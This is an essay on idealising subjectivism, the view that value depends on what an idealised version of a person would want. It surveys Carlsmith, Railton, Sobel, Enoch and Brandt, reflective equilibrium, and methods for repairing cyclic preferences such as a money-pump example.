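# Idealised reflection as a basis for value: how conflicting preferences and intuitions are settled, and what difference it makes

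## What does it mean to base value on what an idealised self would want?

Idealising subjectivism is the metaethical view that what is valuable for a person depends on what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better or had longer to think, rather than on what she happens to want now. Suppose someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin. He wouldn't want to drink it if he knew what it was, and an idealising subjectivist uses this informed preference to work out what is good for him. Philosophers have given accounts of this kind for a person's well-being, for reasons for action and for morality as a whole.

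Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives a more exact definition. Something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would hold certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. "Intrinsically" means for its own sake, not as a means to something else. "Relative to a person" means that the value gives that person reasons to act, but may not give them to others. Evaluative attitudes are desires, preferences, endorsements, commitments and judgements about what is good, and versions of the view differ over which of them count. The idealisation procedure is the set of changes that turns the actual person into the idealised one. Candidates include full information (knowing, and on some accounts vividly grasping, every relevant fact), freedom from bias, more willpower or empathy, consistency, and a very long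 course of argument. The definition leaves open which of these to include, and most of the view's problems arise from that choice.

The definition includes the words "and because" to exclude a rival view that would otherwise satisfy it. Suppose friendship is good whatever anyone thinks of it, and suppose full information includes that fact. A fully informed person would then come to want friendship. Friendship would be valuable exactly when the idealised person wants it, so the "if and only if" would hold, but only because she recognises value that is already there. An idealising subjectivist instead holds that friendship is good for a person because her idealised self would want it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, makes the same point about well-being when he writes that the right sort of desire grounds what is good for a person and does not merely track it. Everyone's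 idealised self could still want the same things, so long as the wanting explains the value.

Peter Railton's account of a person's good comes very close to the view but fails this test. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information and flawless reasoning about means, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie rather than for himself because their needs differ; Lonnie-Plus, for example, has no use for more information. But according to Railton, fluids are good for Lonnie because of underlying facts about his body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus's wants follow from those facts and don't create Lonnie's interest in fluids.

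Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that what an idealised self would want can determine the value of things people want for their own sake. Suppose idealised David would love music and actual David feels nothing for it. Zhuang argues that the idealised preference then gives actual David no reason to go to a music festival. If the reason comes from what actual David already cares about, the value depends on his state of mind after all. An idealising subjectivist can accept that dependence, but she still has to explain why the idealised David's tastes should matter to the actual one.

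### Between present wants and mind-independent value

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and antirealists deny this. The two sides can still agree about what is wrong. Both can say that the Nazis were really bad, as Geoffrey Sayre-McCord observes in *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986). They disagree about what, if anything, makes such a statement true.

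Subjectivists think that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe the simplest version in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely humanity is to reach a very good future. On this view, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. This leaves hardly any room for mistakes about value. If I want to drink what is in the glass, drinking it is good, and there is nothing further to find out. Realism leaves plenty of room for such mistakes, but it requires a kind of fact that many philosophers find hard to believe in.

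Idealising subjectivism is an attempt to explain how people can be wrong about what is valuable without assuming facts about value that are independent of what anyone wants. Carlsmith, who had treated it as something like his best guess, traces its appeal partly to the idea, usually credited to David Hume, that you can learn from the world how to achieve your ends but not which ends to have. People also hope to keep some connection between what is valuable for a person and what actually motivates her.

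Carlsmith admits that this view has an obvious drawback. Someone could be perfectly informed and coherent and still want to maximise suffering, and suffering would then be valuable relative to that person. Railton accepts a milder version of this result. He thinks some people's make-up might mean that unappetising things are essential to their flourishing, and he would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than insist that satisfying it could never be part of anyone's good.

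Academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a "non-robust" form of realism, as Forethought's essay notes, because it allows claims about value to be true. On the definition above, however, it is antirealist, because the truth of those claims depends on attitudes.

### What idealising is supposed to fix

Carlsmith uses a run of short cases to show why anyone would move away from actual attitudes.

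- Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a simple robot with no consciousness, the work of mischievous aliens, and Alfred would stop caring about it in this way if he knew.
- Betty feels passionately about a cause. She would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in.
- Denny is about to buy a grand piano. He knows that the same $10,000 would save several lives in expectation if he gave it to the Against Malaria Foundation, and if he imagined those lives more vividly he would want to give it.
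- Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't have it.

Alfred is mistaken about means. He wants a happy animal, and taking the robot to the park can't give him one. Correcting his mistake doesn't change his ends. The same is true of Lonnie's milk and the glass of petrol. Almost any theory of value can allow for such mistakes, because they require only a goal and a false belief about how to reach it.

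The other cases are harder because the person's ends change. Betty may have no false belief about what her cause achieves, but after learning something about herself, she would drop a cause she had seemed to care about for its own sake. Someone else could learn the same thing and stay committed, since many lasting commitments began as attempts to impress somebody. Denny already knows the facts, so the procedure has to treat imagining them vividly as an improvement on merely knowing them. Harriet knows everything relevant, but she has a sadistic desire that conflicts with a meta-preference, meaning a preference about her own preferences. Idealisers tend to remove the sadism and keep the meta-preference, but Carlsmith points out that both are just desires, and it takes further argument to show why the meta-preference should win.

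Carlsmith suspects that the view is popular partly because people confuse the hard job of forming coherent values with the easy one of correcting errors about means. He illustrates the difference with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" into a slot in its architecture. Anyone could learn what is valuable relative to Clippy by reading the slot, and extra knowledge would only make Clippy better at getting paperclips. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires that the procedure has to turn into coherent values. On this view, a person's values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody can test a proposed procedure by checking whether it preserves them.

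### Where the idea comes from

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already worked through much of this in *The Methods of Ethics*. He starts from Thomas Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and objects that people desire champagne they know will disagree with them. He then considers what someone would desire if he foresaw all the consequences and could fully imagine them. But some conduct changes what a person wants, and a man who sinks into the life of a contented pig may never regret it. The test therefore has to be what he would want now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick thought this notion of a person's good was intelligible and involved no value judgement, only facts about what is and what would be. He nonetheless preferred to define a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with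 reason.

Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory of 1952 uses one idealised judge for everybody. This makes it absolute, as *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) stresses, whereas Carlsmith's view is relative to each person. The reference entry at the Swiss university EPFL lists the observer's traits: all-knowing about non-moral facts, all-perceiving, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Other writers idealise each individual separately. Sobel counts John Rawls's account of a person's good in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a full-information view, alongside those of Railton and Richard Brandt, and Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) as a comparable account of reasons for action. Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), was unusually specific about the procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy.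 The person confronts a desire with relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time, without influence from prestige, evaluative language, rewards or artificially induced moods. If the desire would survive, it is rational. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that an alcoholic's craving might survive any amount of this. Brandt had accepted that some desires people learn early and firmly would count as rational for this reason. Anyone who finds that absurd will want to add something to the procedure, and it is not obvious that facts and logic can determine what to add.

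### Reflective equilibrium

Many idealisers want the person to reflect as well as learn the facts, and the standard picture of moral reflection also comes from Rawls. A person begins with judgements about particular cases and general principles that might explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. Many of her starting judgements are intuitions, which seem right to her before she has any theory to support them. Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains as those people make when they are reasonably well informed, not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. In the narrow version of the method, she mostly makes her original opinions more consistent. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the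 arguments for and against them, and her beliefs about psychology, metaphysics and anything else relevant, and any judgement can be revised.

*Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) gives the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that respect for people means mostly leaving their economic choices alone, and that taxes should provide a good life for everyone. She also believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. She has narrowed her options to two principles. Under the first, justice requires maximising total well-being, which means redistributing wealth from rich to poor. Under the second, which is roughly Rawls's, justice requires fair access to social advantage, and people keep what they deserve under rules that do the most for the worst off.

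The well-being principle fits her determinism, and if she gave up her beliefs about desert and economic choice, she would have a neat and coherent set of views. But she trusts her ethical convictions more than her metaphysics, so she keeps the Rawlsian principle, softens "deserves" to "is entitled to", and limits her belief about taxes to education and healthcare. Someone with the same opinions but more faith in metaphysics might well have chosen the well-being principle, and their views would have been just as coherent.

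Most philosophers treat reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying beliefs. Carlsmith notes that some idealisers think the equilibrium also determines what is valuable, rather than just being evidence of it. On this view, it matters a great deal which version of the process a person uses, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä offer a scheme that generates 256 versions.

### Four choices left open

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people who reflected under good conditions would come to agree about what makes the future good. This is partly because the idealisation procedure has free parameters, which are choices that neither the facts nor the basic idea of idealising settles. An objectively correct procedure would settle them, but people usually become subjectivists because they distrust the idea of objective correctness in ethics. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask why such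 a person should follow a supposedly correct procedure over the one she prefers. Full information may not help much either, since someone can know everything about two conflicting desires and still have to decide which to keep. The essay lists four of these choices, and the sections on them give the technical details.

- How does she resolve preference incoherence, that is, a set of preferences she can't satisfy or rank together, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A? She may not make consistency a priority at all, and decide to live with the conflict.
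- How much weight do her intuitions get against theoretical virtues, the features such as simplicity and explanatory power that count in a theory's favour apart from its fit with intuitions? One principle that explains nearly everything may look better to her than six that match every case, or worse.
- Which arguments persuade her? Betty would take the origin of her feelings as a reason to drop them, and other people in her position would not.
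- How far from her starting preferences will she let the process take her? If it ends in values that she now finds repellent or can't even understand, she could treat that as a discovery, or as a sign that it should have stopped earlier.

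## Why idealise at all, and does full information settle the matter?

These four choices would be less of a problem if the reason for idealising also showed how to do it. David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), argues that subjectivists don't have a good reason to idealise. He compares idealising a person to maintaining a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to change the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. But suppose the time were whatever your watch showed. Then the watch would be right even with a dying battery, and you would have no reason to get it cleaned. Subjectivists think people's attitudes make things valuable, so they seem to have no more reason to idealise those attitudes than you would have to clean that watch.

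A subjectivist will probably reply that idealising gives better answers. If she counted actual desires, she would have to say that the man with the glass of petrol should drink it. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised desires match our judgements about what is good for people, but he doesn't think this is enough, because one could devise many theories that match those judgements. If a subjectivist starts from actual desires and adds conditions whenever the results look bad, the conditions are ad hoc. As Sobel summarises the dilemma, subjectivists have a natural reason to count actual desires, but doing so gives hopeless answers, whereas idealised desires give decent answers, but only realists have good reasons to consult them.

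Enoch also considers David Lewis's appeal to ordinary practice. When people aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the resulting desire more than their original one. Enoch accepts this but thinks it favours realists. In his view, people trust the better-imagined desire because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about value and that imagination helps them see it. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit to revising the ordinary idea of value, because they can keep the practice and give up the assumption. This is a big exception, since Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Bernard Williams all offered their accounts in that spirit.

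Sobel's main reply is that the idealised person does track something independent, namely what each option would be like. Suppose you want to find out which flavour of ice cream you like best. You might clean your palate between tastings, make sure you are equally hungry each time, vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour, and run the test double-blind. These precautions make sense, and you can design them without a view about which flavour you ought to prefer.

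Sobel applies the same reasoning to desires in general. If someone wants a thing because she has a false picture of it, in a sense she wants the thing she imagines and not the real one. A person with what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" wants the option as it really is. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the results they wanted, because it is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Anyone who already had the answers in mind would have picked a more convenient device.

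He then questions whether actual desires deserve to be the default. Enoch argues that subjectivists want a person's good to be connected to her as she is, and that only her actual desires provide this connection. But people who ask the locals where to eat in an unfamiliar town don't feel alienated from the desires they will form on hearing the answer, while they do sometimes feel alienated from desires they already have. If a person's good must not be alien to her, it is odd to count every desire she has, including the ones she wishes she could get rid of.

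This seems right about ice cream and many larger choices, but it justifies less idealising than most subjectivists want. Betty would drop her cause if she knew that she had taken it up to impress Beatrice, but she may already know exactly what the cause's success would be like. She lacks a fact about herself, and Sobel's reason for informing people about their options doesn't show that this fact should count. In another of Carlsmith's cases, a boulder has pinned Ernesto by the hand, and he will die unless he cuts the hand off. He really doesn't want to, although he would want himself to do it if he could reflect dispassionately. Ernesto may also know exactly what both options would be like, so it takes a further argument to show that he should go by the dispassionate desire.

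A referee also worried that the taster in the ice cream test may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, so that the test only tells her how to get one. Sobel answers that Enoch can't make this objection, because Enoch demands the same justification from Donald Hubin, who counts only what people actually want for its own sake and uses information to find the means. This is a fair answer to Enoch, but it does little to answer Carlsmith, who accepts that information can correct mistakes about means and asks what justifies the rest. In his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch again objects to how these philosophers privilege some responses over others.

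Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of idealisation go wrong by treating it as one thing, when it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. On his view, subjectivism itself requires some idealising of people's attitudes, but not the full-information kind that most subjectivists favour. If he is right, Enoch is mistaken to treat unimproved desires as the default, but this doesn't support full-information accounts. A subjectivist could have an excellent reason to sort out a person's muddled attitudes without having any reason to consider what she would want after new experiences.

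In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Antti Kauppinen gives a more practical answer. He argues that Sobel's reply covers at best one part of a theory of what is good for a person and cannot be extended to moral or aesthetic value. He starts from the idea that people who act on every passing desire get into trouble by their own standards, ending up with ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage. So they learn which of their reactions to defer to and which to discount, and they can do this without assuming any independent fact about value. The correction depends on the trouble. Being impartial and sympathetic helps people to get along, judging with experience and without prejudice saves them from boredom, and foresight helps them to get what they want in the long run.

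This is probably the best answer to Enoch, because the reason for idealising comes from what people already want to avoid. It also makes the procedure depend on which problems a person wants to avoid. Kauppinen concedes that solving one problem may create another; for example, taking up the moral point of view might be boring. Someone who dreads conflict and someone who dreads boredom could then have good reasons to idealise themselves differently, and it isn't obvious that either would need full information.

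Some subjectivists prefer not to idealise. A popular argument for idealising is that people who live under oppression often come to want only what they can get, and their good can't consist merely in getting it. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that erasing or replacing such wants by appealing to ideal conditions is a mistake, and that a subjectivist can explain without idealising why these people's well-being extends beyond satisfying those wants. Enoch's question still arises, however. He asks Hubin why only intrinsic desires should count, and he puts much the same question to Robert Noggle, who favours the desires a person identifies with more strongly.

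### Surviving the facts and asking for advice

Suppose a subjectivist does have a good reason to inform people before consulting their desires. Brandt and Railton give detailed but quite different accounts of what this might involve.

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is a causal test of desires. Therapists change what people want partly by confronting them with facts, and Brandt kept only this part of their work, because the rest might bring values into the result. He applied the test to intrinsic desires, those that would persist if the person stopped thinking about consequences. A desire is irrational if it fails the test and rational otherwise. Brandt then proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired", which Sennett calls the substitution thesis. Brandt thought people could use the new term to make every important point they now make with "good", and some others.

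According to Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt's therapy mainly targets idiosyncratic associations from childhood. For example, a man who was bitten by a dog when he was four might hate all dogs. In the therapy, each time he meets a dog, he reminds himself as vividly as he can of how few dogs bite and how this one is behaving. If the hatred fades, Brandt counts it as irrational. Piper objects that this test distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as distinguishing rational desires from irrational ones.

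Another worry is that enough repetition could wear away almost any desire. Brandt's answer was that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repetition "would actually diminish it". Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that this still concerns something merely imaginary, so "actually" doesn't help. That seems too quick, because there can be a fact about how a particular person would respond to a particular treatment. But someone has to specify the treatment, including how many times the person goes over the facts, because a desire that survives fifty repetitions may not survive five thousand.

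A further difficulty is that Brandt divides desires into only two categories. Sennett suggests that three might be more natural: irrational desires, which the therapy would alter; rational ones, which it would create or strengthen; and non-rational ones, which it would not affect. A person's most basic ends may well be desires that facts don't change. Brandt calls all of these rational, so when two of them conflict, both pass his test and it doesn't help the person choose between them.

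Railton asks what a person's informed self would recommend, as Lonnie might ask Lonnie-Plus for advice, rather than putting the person's desires through a treatment. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his general version, in which he calls the actual person A and the informed one A+. He asks what A+ would want A to want or seek if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

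The conditional fallacy is the mistake of defining something by what would happen under certain conditions when those conditions would change that thing. If Lonnie's good were what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself, gaining information would not be good for Lonnie, because Lonnie-Plus already has all of it. Defining Lonnie's good as what Lonnie-Plus would advise for Lonnie avoids this result. An idealising subjectivist can borrow this model and hold, though Railton didn't, that the advice makes things good.

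### Whether anyone could have a perfect forecast

Sobel admits that he loses his reason for idealising if the idealisation can't deliver a perfect forecast. He was one of four philosophers who had earlier doubted that anyone could have such a forecast. Velleman was the earliest of them, in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), followed by Sobel in 1994 and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb in 1995.

Sobel's example is the first kiss. To choose between the first kisses you might have, you would need to know what each would be like. But once you have experienced a few, you can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Whole lives raise the same problem. A nun who has never doubted her faith and a gambler who has never had faith see the world in ways that depend partly on what they haven't experienced. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, describes the complaint as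 being about "stuffing a single head" with very different lives, which may interfere with each other.

Accurate descriptions don't give a person full information about the lives she could lead, because someone who has only read about life in a convent doesn't know what it is like to live there. In his 1994 paper, Sobel considered having her live each life in turn with amnesia about the others, then regain all the memories at the end. Each first kiss would then really be her first. But she still has to compare the lives afterwards, and she needs some temperament to do that. A woman who remembers both the convent and the casino is neither the nun nor the gambler. She may recoil from the casino if she is cautious when the memories return, or from the convent if she is restless. Full information doesn't determine which temperament she should have.

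Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin avoid the comparison by assessing each life separately. As Sobel explains their approach, it is enough to know how strong a person's desires are in a given life and how far that life satisfies them. But the verdict then no longer comes from an idealised self who has considered both lives and prefers one. To someone attracted to idealising subjectivism in particular, this looks more like a different theory than a repair.

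Velleman's criticism also bears on Brandt's requirement that the person represent the facts in an "ideally vivid" way, because presenting the same facts in a different form can change what she wants. For example, someone deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger can read the small risk of dying as a number, or watch a film of the funeral of a donor who died. She can read about the benefit to the recipient in a table, or watch him come home to his children. She will probably donate if she sees the number and the homecoming, and probably won't if she sees the table and the funeral, even though none of this material is false.

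Showing her both films does not obviously solve the problem, because a tiny risk would then take up as much of her attention as a very likely benefit. She could try to make each fact as vivid as it deserves, but she would need to know how much each one matters, which the procedure was meant to work out. The problem is less serious for ice cream, because tasting it is plainly the best way to represent its taste. But for choices like Denny's, between a piano and the lives of people he will never meet, no experience of his own is the obvious standard.

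Even if A+ could exist, A might wonder why he should listen to him. A+ has lived through so much that he may be a stranger to A, and possibly very unlike him. Sobel suggested in 1994 that an informed self might see the actual person's limited life as many healthy people see life with severe brain damage, and want it to end. Asking A+ to imagine himself in A's place doesn't obviously help, since being in A's place may be what horrifies him. And if A+ simply has different tastes, the problem is the same as in Zhuang's example of the music festival, which means nothing to the actual David.

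In a 1996 paper, Rosati proposes that something is good for a person only if she would care about it under certain improved conditions, and only if she would now accept the authority of those conditions, at least when sober and aware. Sobel doesn't adopt the proposal, though he thinks it does better than Enoch's default at keeping a person's good from being alien to her. Rosati's proposal would let David ignore an adviser whose authority he rejects. But it also means that a person's present attitudes partly determine how she is idealised, so two people with different attitudes could legitimately consult different advisers.

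### What an informed person still has to settle

Carlsmith has an argument that would apply even if a better description of A+ resolved all these difficulties, so that A+ was possible and the form of his knowledge was faultless. It starts from the Humean view that draws many people to subjectivism.

1. You can't work out from the facts alone which things to want for their own sake, or which to give up when two of them conflict.
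2. This isn't because you know too few facts. A description of how things are doesn't by itself settle what to pursue.
3. Learning more facts only gives you a longer description, and learning all of them gives you a complete one. That doesn't settle what to pursue either.
4. So a fully informed person may know exactly how her ends conflict and what each choice would cost her, but she still has to settle the conflict.

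Carlsmith does think full information is special. If there are no independent facts about value, a person who knows everything has nothing left to learn from the world, so she has no reason to put off a decision. But this only shows that she is in a good position to decide. He also points out that some people care little about the truth and would choose to believe comfortable falsehoods if they could. A procedure that makes such a person learn everything first overrides something she wants, and a subjectivist needs to explain why it should.

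Many conflicts rest on factual mistakes, and subjectivists are right to expect full information to clear these up. Suppose Ines wants to take a job in Lisbon and also wants to live near her father, who is eighty. She might discover that he has always wanted to move to Lisbon, or that the job is tedious. Either discovery would end the conflict without her having to weigh her career against her father.

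But the facts could also fail to settle Ines's conflict. The job could be as good as she hopes, and her father could hate the move and be lonely without her. Imagining all this vividly would make her want both things more, and she would have no mistake left to correct. Harriet's case is similar, because she knows both that she has a sadistic desire and that she wishes she didn't.

Brandt's work suggests a better reply. Learning facts can change what people want without giving them a reason for the change, as when the man's hatred of dogs wears off. Ines might learn that her longing for Lisbon goes back to one happy holiday when she was sixteen, think about this every morning for a month, and find that the longing has gone. A Humean can accept that this happens. The fourth step of Carlsmith's argument is too strong if it means that every conflict survives full information, because some conflicts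 will end when one of the competing desires disappears.

This reduces the number of conflicts, but somebody still has to decide whether losing the longing settles the question or is merely a side effect of brooding on it. Ines could reasonably think that a desire is no worse for having begun on holiday. The result also depends on how often and in what form she thinks about the holiday, and perhaps on what she has thought about beforehand. If neither desire fades, the therapy cannot settle the conflict between them. Piper finds a similar limit in Brandt's own use of the method in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. Brandt believed that people who had been through the therapy would choose to live in a society with a utilitarian moral code. Piper argues that this choice depends mainly on a benevolence they have independently of the therapy.

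Perhaps the subjectivist can add something to full information without bringing in values of her own. Sobel distinguishes substantive idealisations from procedural ones. A substantive idealisation requires people to want whatever is really worth wanting, which a subjectivist can't say. A procedural one doesn't rule out any object of desire in advance. But Sobel notes that privileging the desires people have on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin would also count as procedural, so he adds that the procedure should reveal the person's genuine concerns. This is a good reason to ignore desires someone has only while wearing a hat. It doesn't help Ines much, since both of her concerns are genuine and she already knows about them.

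Other idealisers would add calm, empathy or freedom from bias. Piper notes in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's method already assumes the value of analysis and self-scrutiny over spontaneous self-expression. She accepts this because she thinks rational dialogue needs such assumptions, but they are still assumptions about value. Carlsmith asks why a person should consult her desires when she is calm rather than impassioned, and what could count as an evaluative bias if there is no evaluative truth. A calm Ines might take the job, and a more tender-hearted one might stay. With full information, Ines would know this about herself, but she wouldn't know which version of herself was the right one to consult, because on an antirealist view there is no independent fact about that.

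## How can inconsistent preferences be made consistent, and does the method change the result?

Ines can't have everything she wants, but better luck could solve that. It wouldn't help people whose preferences don't all fit a single ranking of their options, or who rank things differently at different times. Four kinds of conflict are common.

- Some preferences go round in a circle. Francene, in another of Carlsmith's cases, would rather spend her holiday in New York than in San Francisco, in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, and in Los Angeles than in New York.
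- Some preferences change with the way someone puts the question. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered people pairs of bets, one more likely to win and the other with a bigger prize. People who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one. In a famous problem of Kahneman and Tversky's, 72% of people chose a programme that would save 200 out of 600 lives for certain. In a second group, who read that 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.
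- Some preferences conflict over time. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He would like to, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.
- Some desires conflict with a meta-preference. Harriet wishes she weren't sadistic. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to be a person who values frivolity a little more.

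On paper, Francene's case is the hardest, since her three preferences can't all appear in one ranking. Fernando's values may be coherent both now and when he is seventy, but he has to decide which set to act on. Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value, and he spends the second part of the book on how to set the weights. With the 600 lives, people have a clear preference under each description but need to know which description to go by. Full information doesn't settle this, because it includes both descriptions, and "200 will live" is no more accurate than "400 will die".

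### Does anyone have to be consistent?

The usual argument that Francene should change her preferences is the money pump. Suppose she has a ticket to New York. She prefers Los Angeles to New York, so she pays a dealer $10 to swap. She prefers San Francisco to Los Angeles, so she pays another $10. She prefers New York to San Francisco, so she pays a third $10 and ends up with the ticket she started with and $30 less. Her preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can start again. Carlsmith suggests that if Francene thought about losses like these, she would settle on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third.

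This works only if she considers each offer on its own. Suppose she knows that all three offers are coming, and that the dealer will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that she would swap a San Francisco ticket for a New York one. Accepting the second offer would therefore take her to New York, so she refuses it and keeps her Los Angeles ticket. She has paid $10 to go to a city she prefers to New York. Decision theorists have designed more elaborate series of offers to exploit people who look ahead. But few people meet such a dealer, and Francene could protect herself with a rule against buying the same ticket twice. In his chapter on people who care less about the distant future, Pettigrew also denies that being exploitable makes someone irrational.

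Even when the pump works, the argument relies on Francene also wanting to keep her money. This is the right sort of reason to give a subjectivist, but it makes consistency worth only as much as the money she would otherwise lose. If she is very attached to all three preferences and dealers are rare, she might reasonably accept the risk. The argument also doesn't settle which preference she should change, since reversing any one of the three would stop the pump.

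Francene could also deny that her preferences form a cycle. Perhaps she prefers Los Angeles to New York because it would feel joyless to turn down a beach for another crowded city. In that case, New York with the beach turned down isn't the same option as New York with San Francisco turned down, and a consistent ranking can rank them differently. This might well be true of her. But anyone can say something similar about any cycle, and if that is always allowed, consistency no longer rules out any preferences.

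Carlsmith asks more generally why coherence should be a hard constraint, as many idealisers treat it, rather than one of the things a person cares about, to be weighed against the rest. As a hard constraint, it can eliminate her other values wholesale. He thinks there is more to say in favour of coherence, but doesn't say what. One answer is that idealising subjectivists want the idealised self's preferences to determine what is best. If the best holiday for Francene is the one her idealised self would most want, and her idealised self still has all three preferences, then there is no best holiday, because for each city there is another she would rather visit. This gives the theorist a good reason to want coherence, but it gives Francene one only when she has to choose between all three cities. She is still free to be incoherent about things she will never have to decide.

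Another option is to leave some things unranked. Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Neither may be true of Ines. Suppose the employer in Lisbon offers her an extra €500 and she still doesn't prefer to go. If she had been indifferent between going and staying with her father, the extra money would have made her prefer going. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy human preferences, argues that utility functions leave out the possibility that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. It also disputes that expected utility theory, which assumes completeness, is the right standard of rationality for people or machines. If this is correct, an idealised Ines could know everything, reason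 perfectly and still leave going and staying unranked.

Incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped. Ines could give up the Lisbon job with the €500 in order to stay, then give up staying for the same job without the €500, and neither step would go against any of her preferences. She can easily avoid this by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything worse.

Francene would have to give up more to leave her ranking incomplete. Suppose she leaves New York and San Francisco unranked but still prefers San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York. If her preferences are transitive (whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C), then she prefers San Francisco to New York after all. The same thing happens whichever pair she leaves unranked, so she must give up two of her three preferences to have any gap in her ranking. She could keep only the preference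 for New York over San Francisco and have no view about how Los Angeles compares with either. Given a choice of all three, she could then go to New York or Los Angeles, but not to San Francisco.

### Repairing Francene's preferences

Suppose Francene wants a complete ranking. The smallest change that would give her one is to reverse a single preference and keep the other two.

- If she reverses New York over San Francisco, she gets San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York.
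- If she reverses San Francisco over Los Angeles, she gets Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco.
- If she reverses Los Angeles over New York, she gets New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles.

Each repair puts a different city first. The cycle is symmetric, so she needs further information to choose between the repairs.

Francene might consider how strong her preferences are. Suppose she prefers New York to San Francisco with a strength of 6, San Francisco to Los Angeles with a strength of 3, and Los Angeles to New York with a strength of 2. These could be the amounts she would pay for each swap, in tens of dollars. They can't be distances on a single scale of utility, because New York would then be 6 + 3 = 9 points above Los Angeles, but she puts it 2 points below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found ways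 to represent the strength of preferences on such a scale. But their utility functions reflect an ordering that a person already has, and Francene doesn't have one yet.

She might also consider where her preferences came from. Suppose she prefers New York to San Francisco because an old boyfriend used to sneer at San Francisco, and she is embarrassed to find that she still agrees with him. She could use these facts to make her preferences consistent in three ways.

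| Method | Resulting ranking | Preferences overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Override the weakest preference | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | Los Angeles over New York (2) |
| Rank by net strength | New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco | San Francisco over Los Angeles (3), Los Angeles over New York (2) |
| Discard the preference whose source she disowns | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | New York over San Francisco (6) |

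Overriding the weakest preference disturbs her least, because she gives up only something she barely minded about. The method is also easy to apply, since she only has to know which preference is weakest, without putting numbers on any of them. However, it would give the same answer if the strengths were 6, 3 and 2.9, and it seems odd to overturn one preference completely and leave another untouched when they are almost equally strong.

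Ranking by net strength uses all the numbers. For each city, she adds the strengths of the preferences for it and subtracts the strengths of those against it. New York gets 6 − 2 = +4, San Francisco gets 3 − 6 = −3, and Los Angeles gets 2 − 3 = −1. This amounts to spreading the inconsistency evenly over the three comparisons. If the strengths were distances on one scale, they would add up to zero around the circle, but they add up to 11. Subtracting a third of 11 from each leaves 7/3, −2/3 and −5/3, so New York now beats San Francisco by 7/3, Los Angeles beats San Francisco by 2/3, and New York beats Los Angeles by 5/3. This is the ranking in the table.

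That makes sense if Francene thinks of her preferences as rough measurements, each slightly off, but less sense if two of them are right and the third is a mistake. The method also overturns two preferences when overturning one would have been enough, and one of the two is stronger than the preference the first method overrides.

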